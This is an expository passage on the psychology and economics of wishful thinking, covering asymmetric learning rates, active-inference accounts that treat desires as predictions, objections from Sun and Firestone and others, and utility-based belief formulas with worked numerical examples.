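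In 2017, Lefebvre and colleagues fitted separate learning rates to outcomes that were better and worse than expected, and found that the rate for better outcomes was higher. An asymmetry like this can produce an overestimate that doesn't fade with experience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rates are 0.3 and 0.1 and that a machine pays out half the time. If the person's estimate of the chance of winning is V, wins raise it by an average of 0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − V) per round, and losses lower it by an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × V. The two balance when V is 0.75, so the estimate will settle around 75% rather than 50%.

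Zhou, Guo and Yu write in *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* that researchers had used such unequal rates to explain why people keep choosing one option when others are just as good. A player with an inflated opinion of one machine has little reason to try the rest.

In later experiments, people also saw what the option they had turned down would have paid. For these unchosen options, the asymmetry reversed, and people learned more from payoffs that were worse than expected. If the invented learning rates are swapped, the estimate for a machine that pays out half the time settles at 25%. Even after hours of watching two identical machines, a player could still rate the chosen one at 75% and the other at 25%.

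The reversal suggests that people give more weight to whatever confirms their choice. If they simply gave high payoffs more weight, they would overrate both machines. Desire may still be involved, because someone who has chosen one machine may hope that the other does badly, so as not to regret the choice. But people can favour evidence that fits what they have already seen without wishing for anything. Coutts's students gave more weight to the more common signal even when they had no stake in the dice. We can't tell from the learning rates alone whether a player hopes to have chosen well or has merely come to expect it.

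Zhou and colleagues propose an explanation in which players give good news no special treatment. In their Bayesian model, the player assumes that a machine's true payout rate is hidden and may change at any time, so what the player learned many rounds ago may no longer hold. For example, a player might rate two machines at 60%, expect an unfamiliar machine to pay out 40% of the time, and think there is a 10% chance in each round that a machine's rate has been reset. After five rounds without trying the second machine, the player's estimate for it has fallen to about 52%. The estimate for the first machine would fall too, but the player keeps correcting it with new results. The player therefore stays with the first machine, even after giving wins and losses their proper weight.

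Zhou and colleagues report that their model fit people's choices better than one with unequal learning rates. They add that losing interest in neglected options helps people do nearly as well as possible when payout rates are stable, because it offsets their mistaken assumption that the rates keep changing. Sticking with one machine is therefore not necessarily a sign of optimism. Their explanation works less well when people see the payoffs of both machines, because their knowledge of the rejected one then stays up to date. The reversal for unchosen options probably needs another explanation, such as a bias towards confirming one's choice.

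Another reason for caution is that researchers infer players' expectations from their choices. A player may repeat a choice out of habit while rating both machines the same, so choices between slot machines could be as poor a guide to belief as guesses about cards.

### Is wanting the outcome enough?

Students did not detectably favour encouraging signals when the right roll of the dice would win them $80, or when £10 depended on an urn. Money did affect forecasts in Mayraz's experiment, but his students had to decide what a price chart implied. Coutts and Barron told people exactly how reliable each signal was, which left less room for interpretation. The evidence so far suggests that wanting an outcome is not enough to make people weigh clear signals unequally, although a small effect remains possible.

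It may also matter whether the person gains something from holding the belief. A student can spend years enjoying the belief that she is clever, but she can enjoy believing that the dice fell well for a few minutes at most, until she finds out. A dissertation, *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence*, describes a laboratory experiment, published in 2022, in which participants revised their estimates of their own rank optimistically when they did not expect to learn it soon, but without bias when they were about to find out. Participants presumably wanted a high rank in both situations, so the strength of that desire can't explain the difference. The result makes more sense if people also want to *believe* that they rank highly, and can satisfy this second desire only when they don't expect to learn the truth soon.

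These results are hard to explain on the single-state view, because the desire persists while its supposed effect on expectations appears only sometimes. They don't refute the view, since Coutts compared how people respond to signals, and a desire that was itself a prediction might instead raise the estimate they start with. Conservatism is at best weak evidence for the view. If wanting to be clever is a prediction with high precision, evidence about one's ability should shift it little in either direction, and Mobius and colleagues did find that students responded about half as strongly to news about themselves as to news about a robot. But Coutts's students also revised too little about dice that they had no reason to care about, so underreacting to evidence is not a reliable sign of a desire.

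Desire and expectation differ more clearly in how much students would pay to learn their results. At the end of their experiment, Mobius and colleagues asked students to bid for $2 alone, and for $2 together with an email saying whether they had really scored in the top half. About 9% bid less for the money with the email, so they would have given up some money not to know. Less confident students were more likely to do this. Low confidence seems to have been a cause, because the researchers had randomly given some students harder versions of the test, which made them less sure they had done well.

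The students who most wanted to avoid the email were those who thought a high rank less likely. Students who didn't care about their rank would have had no reason to pay to avoid hearing it. If caring about it meant confidently predicting a place in the top half, these students should have expected the email to bring good news. They seem to have wanted a result that they did not expect.

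## Unwelcome forecasts, and how desire could bias a separate belief

People often expect an outcome and try to prevent it. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) give the example of someone who knows himself well enough to predict that he will drink too much on an evening out. He asks his friends to keep an eye on him and takes less cash than usual. The ordinary explanation is that he believes he will drink too much and wants not to.

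If the same kind of state serves as both belief and desire, his behaviour is harder to explain. On the single-state account of hunger, a person who predicts being fed builds up error until they eat. Likewise, a sober evening conflicts with his prediction that he will overdrink, and another round would remove the error. His friends now predict that he will overdrink too, so they should encourage him to drink. Sun and Firestone point out that, clinical self-sabotage aside, people don't behave like this. People who expect the stock market to crash don't try to cause it, and people who expect their favourite politician to lose don't canvass for the opponent.

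Sun and Firestone consider two possible answers. The man may not know his own predictions and may, deep down, predict that he will drink moderately. Or he may predict that he will either overdrink or prevent it by taking less cash. They object that the first answer would mean people are implausibly ignorant of their own minds, while the second doesn't explain which alternatives the prediction should include or which of them he will make true. Neither answer seems to explain the person who expects a crash and does nothing about it.

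A defender could also appeal to precision, the confidence that sets a prediction's weight. The prediction of moderation might be precise enough to drive action while the prediction of overdrinking is not. But if the man has drunk too much on each of the last fifty Fridays, the evidence supports a confident prediction that he will do it again, so the prediction of moderation must get its precision from something other than evidence. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that this precision depends on how confident the agent is that its actions can bring about the predicted state. But the man can get drunk at least as reliably as he can stay sober, so this confidence wouldn't favor the prediction of moderation.

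### What makes a prediction optimistic

Sun and Firestone also object to explaining behaviour by "optimistic" predictions. Being optimistic means, roughly, predicting that you will get what you want. An optimistic ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation, while other optimists would predict a feast with friends. We have to know what the ascetic wants to know which predictions are optimistic for her, but the theory was supposed to explain behaviour without appealing to desires.

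Defining optimism by what keeps the body alive doesn't solve the problem. Sun and Firestone imagine equipping the dark room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. An agent that predicted only healthy bodily states would have no reason to leave, but most people would have one. The ascetic also shows that people don't always follow their evolved drives.

A defender can answer that "optimistic" is only a theorist's label, and that the brain contains precise predictions, none of them marked as optimistic. This removes the circularity, but the theorist still has to say why the ascetic predicts meditation. If the only evidence for her prediction is that she meditates, the prediction doesn't explain why she meditates. Sun and Firestone compare this with behaviourism, which explained behaviour by reinforcement and had to add a new reinforcer for each behaviour that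 the existing ones couldn't explain. Explanations by desire can be just as empty, as when someone says that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. So this objection removes an advantage claimed for the single-state view but doesn't refute the view, for which the man who tries not to drink is a bigger problem.

### Feared outcomes and imminent news

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, found that people sometimes give higher probabilities to worse outcomes. If wanting to avoid an outcome meant predicting that it won't happen, they should give lower ones. Participants saw a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells, each standing for an apple tree. Some read that the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous fruit and that the farmer's young daughter often picked apples there. Others read that the fruit was merely sour. Both groups saw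 the same three grids, with yellow making up less than 5%, half or more than 90% of the cells. They then estimated the chance that a randomly picked apple would be bad.

The estimates were higher when the apples were poisonous. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 5 percentage points in the first experiment and about 3 in two larger replications.

Harris and colleagues attribute the difference to one kind of mistake doing more harm than the other. If people underestimate the danger, the farmer may not protect his daughter, whereas if they overestimate it, he only takes needless precautions. Suppose a participant thinks that the true share of bad trees is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and that each point of underestimation does three times as much harm as a point of overestimation. Her best answer is 55%, because the truth is then three times as likely to be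 below her answer as above it. She can give that answer while her belief remains centred on 50%.

In another experiment, the researchers tested this explanation by telling all participants that the apples were poisonous. Some participants read that the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence and had asked for their estimate. Others read that he had tried everything and could do nothing more. Estimates were about 3 points higher when the farmer could still act.

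A final experiment with 205 people replaced the orchard with a training site for air force pilots, where falling debris might land on a town or on wasteland. People gave higher estimates for the town than for the wasteland only when the air force was still considering the site. However, this effect was not significantly larger than the effect when the site was not under consideration, so the experiment supports the explanation only weakly. Harris also ran two experiments about a bomber that had to release its bomb over either a city or empty fields, and the severity of the outcome made no difference to people's estimates.

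These results don't fit the idea that desiring an outcome is a way of predicting it. Participants presumably wanted the girl to live whether or not her father could build a fence, but their estimates differed. The stories were invented, though, and the desires may have been weak. The results also show that a stated probability can be partly a recommendation, so desire can change what people say without changing what they believe.

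Some people become less hopeful when they are about to find out the truth. In 1998, Taylor and Shepperd led participants to believe that they were being tested for a medical condition, which was either serious or mild. If the condition was serious, participants lost their optimism when they expected to get their results soon. Among those who didn't expect to get results, seriousness made no difference to optimism. Someone about to get a test result surely wants to be healthy as much as someone who will never get one. Perhaps a second desire, to avoid disappointment or bad luck, makes people less inclined to expect what they want most.

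A proponent of active inference might say that people give their optimistic predictions less precision when they are about to receive evidence. This could describe the change but doesn't explain it, because nobody has yet learned anything about their health.

### Craving without expected pleasure

Yon and colleagues cite addiction research by Robinson and Berridge, which found that people can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. The expectation of pleasure (called "liking") and the craving (called "wanting") depend on different mechanisms. Yon and colleagues suggest that a similar split may matter in obsessive-compulsive disorder, where people feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect.

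This evidence shows that wanting a drug differs from expecting to enjoy it. The single-state view needs wanting a drug to be the same as expecting to *take* it, and it is less clear that these differ. Yon and colleagues themselves describe "wanting" as an expectation about one's future actions, and a defender of the view could agree. A better test would be a patient on a locked ward who is certain that he can't get the drug. If he still craves it, he wants to take it without expecting to.

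### Whether precision can do the work of desire

Yon and colleagues' main argument against the single-state view is that no level of precision lets one prediction work as a desire and a belief at the same time. Suppose someone's hand is resting on a table, 40 centimetres from a cup. To reach for the cup, according to active inference, the brain predicts that the hand is already there, and reflexes move the arm to make the prediction true. Meanwhile, the senses report that the hand hasn't moved. When the brain combines the two, it weights each by its precision:

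estimated distance moved = (precision of prediction × 40 cm + precision of senses × 0 cm) / (precision of prediction + precision of senses)

If the prediction has nine times the precision of the senses, the brain estimates that the hand has moved 36 centimetres. The prediction is then strong enough to drive the arm, but the estimate is badly wrong. If the senses have nine times the precision of the prediction, the estimate is 4 centimetres, which is nearly right, but the sensory evidence has mostly overridden the prediction. If both have equal precision, the estimate is 20 centimetres, which is neither where the hand is nor where the person wants it.

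In active inference's account of movement, the brain turns down the signals from the arm until the movement has happened. Yon and colleagues reply that people can monitor their movements as they make them. For example, someone whose hand gets knocked off course while reaching can correct it, which requires registering both where the hand is and where they want it.

The argument shows that one prediction can't both track the hand and direct it at the same time, but the single-state view requires only that beliefs and desires be the same *kind* of state. A defender could therefore propose that the brain makes two predictions about the hand, a flexible one about where it is now and a fixed one about where it will be. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not distinguish beliefs from desires, as long as others do. But once the brain uses one prediction to track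 the hand and the other to direct it, and protects the second from the evidence that revises the first, it effectively has a separate belief and desire.

Junker and colleagues describe a related problem about learning, raised by the philosopher Colin Klein. For the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" to make a person look for water, the person has to keep it through long periods of thirst, despite ordinary evidence against it. But someone who learns that the water is contaminated should drop the prediction at once. A defender of the view that desires are predictions can add an exception for contaminated water, but would then need exceptions for salt water, someone else's water and countless other cases. If desires are separate from predictions, the person can stop wanting that water without changing their beliefs about thirst and drinking.

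Van de Cruys and colleagues, who hold that a prediction's precision determines whether it acts as a goal or a belief, reply that people learn when to change the world and when to revise the prediction. They also point out that some predictions are self-fulfilling. When patients confidently expect a treatment to relieve pain, even a placebo can reduce the spinal cord's response to pain, and the effect varies with their confidence.

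This reply explains how a goal can turn into a belief over time, but not how someone can have both at once. If the child who saw herself as a math whiz now expects to do badly and still studies every evening, her accurate belief about her ability can't be what makes her study.

### Separate distributions for expecting and preferring

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer answer the critics differently. They point out that models of decision-making already contain counterparts of belief and desire, even if models of motor control need not contain them.

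Such a model handles the man who fears that he will drink too much without difficulty. When it compares plans, one consideration is "risk", which measures how far the outcomes the agent expects from a plan are from the outcomes it prefers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his preferences give a probability of 90% to staying sober and 10% to getting drunk. If he takes his usual amount of cash, he expects an 80% chance of getting drunk, and with less cash he expects 20%. The risk of each plan is

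risk = Σ expected probability × ln(expected probability / preferred probability)

where the sum covers both outcomes. The risk is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36 with the usual cash and 0.04 with less cash. He therefore takes less cash. His pessimistic forecast doesn't fulfil itself, because it describes what would happen under one plan and he picks another. Nor does he have to believe at any point that he is likely to stay sober with a full wallet.

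This reply can keep the single-state view's vocabulary, but it abandons the view as a claim about what states do. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write in a 2022 textbook, quoted by Junker and colleagues, that the approach "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". Expectations and preferences do have the same mathematical form in the model, but they have different functions. Similarly, a household budget and a bank statement both list sums of money, but if the budget allows £200 for food and the statement shows £260, the family should change its spending, not the statement. Likewise, if the man expects to get drunk and prefers not to, the model changes his plan rather than his forecast.

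A proponent could try to restore the single kind of state by having the agent learn its preferences the way it learns everything else. Junker and colleagues discuss such a model, by Sajid and colleagues, in which an agent comes to prefer the outcomes it observes most often. They imagine the agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti and orders it from then on. In the simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles. If the same evidence shapes both preferences and expectations, it is hard to see how the agent could come to like one thing and expect another. Avoiding this result requires a separate learning rule for preferences, but then the two kinds of state differ in how they change as well as in what they do.

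### Choosing a pleasant belief at a cost

If beliefs and desires are separate, wishful thinking still needs an explanation. Some economists start from the fact that beliefs can be pleasant or unpleasant to hold. In *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy (2019) model people who get utility from their beliefs and therefore interpret information optimistically. To stop these people from believing anything they like, they penalize beliefs that are too far from those an objective observer would hold.

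Let q be the probability that the evidence supports for an outcome, p the probability that the person adopts, and u the utility of the outcome. In a simple version of the model, the person picks the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p × u − c × Σ p × ln(p/q)

where each sum covers all the outcomes. The first sum is expected utility, calculated with the adopted beliefs. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, which is zero when p equals q. The number c sets how costly it is to depart from the evidence.

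Raising the probability of one outcome slightly adds u to the first sum for each unit of probability, and adds c × [ln(p/q) + 1] to the cost. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising one means lowering another. At the best set of beliefs, the net gain, u − c × [ln(p/q) + 1], must therefore be the same for every outcome, or the person could do better by shifting probability from one outcome to another. This means that ln(p/q) equals u/c minus a constant that is the same for all outcomes, so

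p is proportional to q × e^(u/c)

Suppose the forecast gives the farmer a 50% chance of rain, rain is worth 1 to him, dry weather is worth 0, and c is 2. The formula multiplies the odds of rain by e^0.5, or 1.65, which raises his estimate to 62%. The table compares this estimate with other beliefs he could adopt.

| Believed chance of rain | Expected utility | Cost of departing from the evidence | Net benefit |
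|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 62% | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.39 | −0.39 |

In this model, some wishful thinking is always worthwhile because a small departure from the evidence does very little harm. The bias shrinks in percentage points as the evidence becomes more decisive. It raises a forecast of 90% to 94%, but a forecast of 99% only to 99.4%.

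Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, derives the same formula without assuming that people choose their beliefs. He assumes that payoffs can influence beliefs within certain limits. For example, adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change beliefs, no desire can make a person doubt something that is certain, and changing one outcome's payoff doesn't affect the relative probabilities of the others. He proves that beliefs must then be proportional to q × e^(ψu), where ψ measures a person's optimism. ψ takes the place of 1/c, but it can also be negative, which makes the person a pessimist.

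The formula implies that people's beliefs can change when their interests change, even if they learn nothing new. Mayraz uses this to explain a 1968 finding by Knox and Inkster that people at a racetrack became more confident in a horse after betting on it. In his paper on the wheat-price experiment, he acknowledges that the finding could have another explanation, because the horse's performance also reflects on the bettor's judgement.

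He also applies the model to crime. Suppose a thief has a 20% chance of being caught, the punishment would lower his utility by 1 unit, and ψ is 1. The thief will estimate his chance of being caught at about 8%. If the punishment doubles, he has more reason to hope he gets away with it, and his estimate falls to about 3%. His expected punishment falls from 0.084 to 0.065 units, so the harsher penalty deters him less than the milder one.

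The formula fits some of the experiments better than others. It agrees with the larger bias Mayraz found for uncertain price charts. But it also implies that the prospect of winning a dollar should raise estimates for an evenly split deck of cards, and students in experiments by Windschitl and colleagues put the chance at 50% whatever they stood to win or lose. They could be nearly certain of the chance while still unsure which card would come up. To fit both kinds of result, c would have to be much higher when people know the odds than when they have to judge them, and the formula alone doesn't explain why.

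It also doesn't explain why people lose their optimism just before bad news might arrive. In the version with a cost, c is positive, so a bad outcome always seems less likely than the evidence suggests. Mayraz's version allows pessimism, but ψ is supposed to be a stable trait that applies to all of a person's judgements. The model needs another desire, such as the wish to avoid disappointment, to explain why someone is hopeful at first and gloomy on the day of the test result.

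The formula depends on how the model measures a belief's distance from the evidence. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, use a threshold-based measure and find that wishful thinkers then act as if they were maximising the average utility of the better outcomes. In a simple case, a person ignores the worst fifth of the possibilities and weighs the rest correctly. Under the exponential formula, however, a bad outcome can seem unlikely but never impossible.

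### Why the formula cannot decide between the views

An agent that treats its goals as predictions can arrive at the same beliefs. Such an agent could plan by conditioning on success, which means assuming that it will succeed and inferring what must then be true. Suppose the farmer assumes he will do well, and thinks his chance of doing well in each kind of weather is proportional to e^(u/c). By Bayes' rule, the probability of rain given success is proportional to q × e^(u/c), so his estimate is again 62%. Mayraz notes that optimists in his model reason like Bayesians who take their own payoffs as evidence.

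Even if people's estimates followed the formula perfectly, researchers couldn't tell whether a desire had acted as a prediction or had influenced a separate belief. An estimate alone also doesn't show what a person wants. A farmer who hopes for rain may see a forecast of 50% and believe the chance is 62%. A neighbour who doesn't care whether it rains may believe the same after seeing a forecast of 62%. Only the farmer would pay to make it rain. To predict this difference, a model must include how much each of them values rain as well as how likely each thinks it is.

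### Feelings as evidence

In the economists' models, desire pulls beliefs away from what the evidence supports. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024), in *Bayesianism and wishful thinking are compatible*, argue that a person can think wishfully and still follow Bayes' rule. On their account, setting a goal gives people new feelings, which a Bayesian can treat as evidence. Two people with the same initial beliefs and opposite goals can then reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

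Suppose two lawyers read the same file, which leaves the chance that the defendant is innocent at 50%. The idea of innocence feels right to the defence lawyer and wrong to the prosecutor. Suppose both have also learned that an idea is 1.5 times as likely to feel right when it is true as when it is false, and 1.5 times as likely to feel wrong when it is false as when it is true. By Bayes' rule, the defence lawyer should then move to 60% and the prosecutor to 40%.

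Whether this is good reasoning depends on what they know about their feelings. If the defence lawyer realises that the idea would have felt right to her whatever the truth, because she took the case, the feeling is no evidence about guilt and she should stay at 50%. So the account works best when people can't tell how much of a feeling comes from the goal. It could also explain why desire seems to have so little effect on estimates about cards, since someone who knows that half the deck is marked has no reason to rely on a feeling. On this account, desire and belief are separate states, and desire affects belief through a feeling that the person takes for evidence.

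### Reward and the direction of thought

Desire may also affect which thoughts people pursue. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022), suggests that wishful thinking comes from applying reinforcement learning in the wrong place. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeats what has brought reward and avoids what has brought punishment. This works well for actions but would be disastrous for vision, because someone who learned from fright to stop seeing lions would soon get eaten. Thinking falls in between, because its purpose is to find out what is true, as with vision, but people also choose what to think about, as they choose their actions. Someone who feels bad whenever they think about an unpaid tax bill may learn not to think about it.

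Steven Byrnes, a researcher and critic of the free energy principle on which active inference rests, makes a similar proposal. He uses "valence" to mean the brain's running signal of how good or bad a thought is. People tend to keep and develop thoughts with positive valence and drop those with negative valence, so a belief can become biased even if the person never misjudges a piece of evidence.

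For example, suppose the farmer starts at even odds and could think of five signs of rain, each of which should double the odds of rain, and five signs of dry weather, each of which should halve them. If he thought about all ten, he would end up at 50%. But suppose he thinks about all five signs of rain and only two of the signs of dry weather. Even if he gives each of those seven signs the right weight, his odds of rain become 2^5 divided by 2^2, or 8 to 1, which is 89%.

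This explanation fits much of the evidence. The bias should be small when people are told the probability or the exact reliability of a signal, because they have little to think about, and larger when they have to interpret a price chart or recall what they know about a football team. The explanation also fits the experiment in which people chose to read less in support of an outcome that would cost them money. Accuracy bonuses might not help much, because people can try hard to be accurate without noticing which thoughts they failed to pursue.

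But people don't always turn away from unpleasant thoughts. An anxious person may lie awake going over everything that could go wrong. If reward alone determined which thoughts people pursued, this would be hard to explain. Perhaps threats capture attention even when they are unpleasant to think about, which would be useful when there is still time to act. In that case, wanting to avoid an outcome could make people underestimate its likelihood when they can put it out of mind and overestimate it when they can't.
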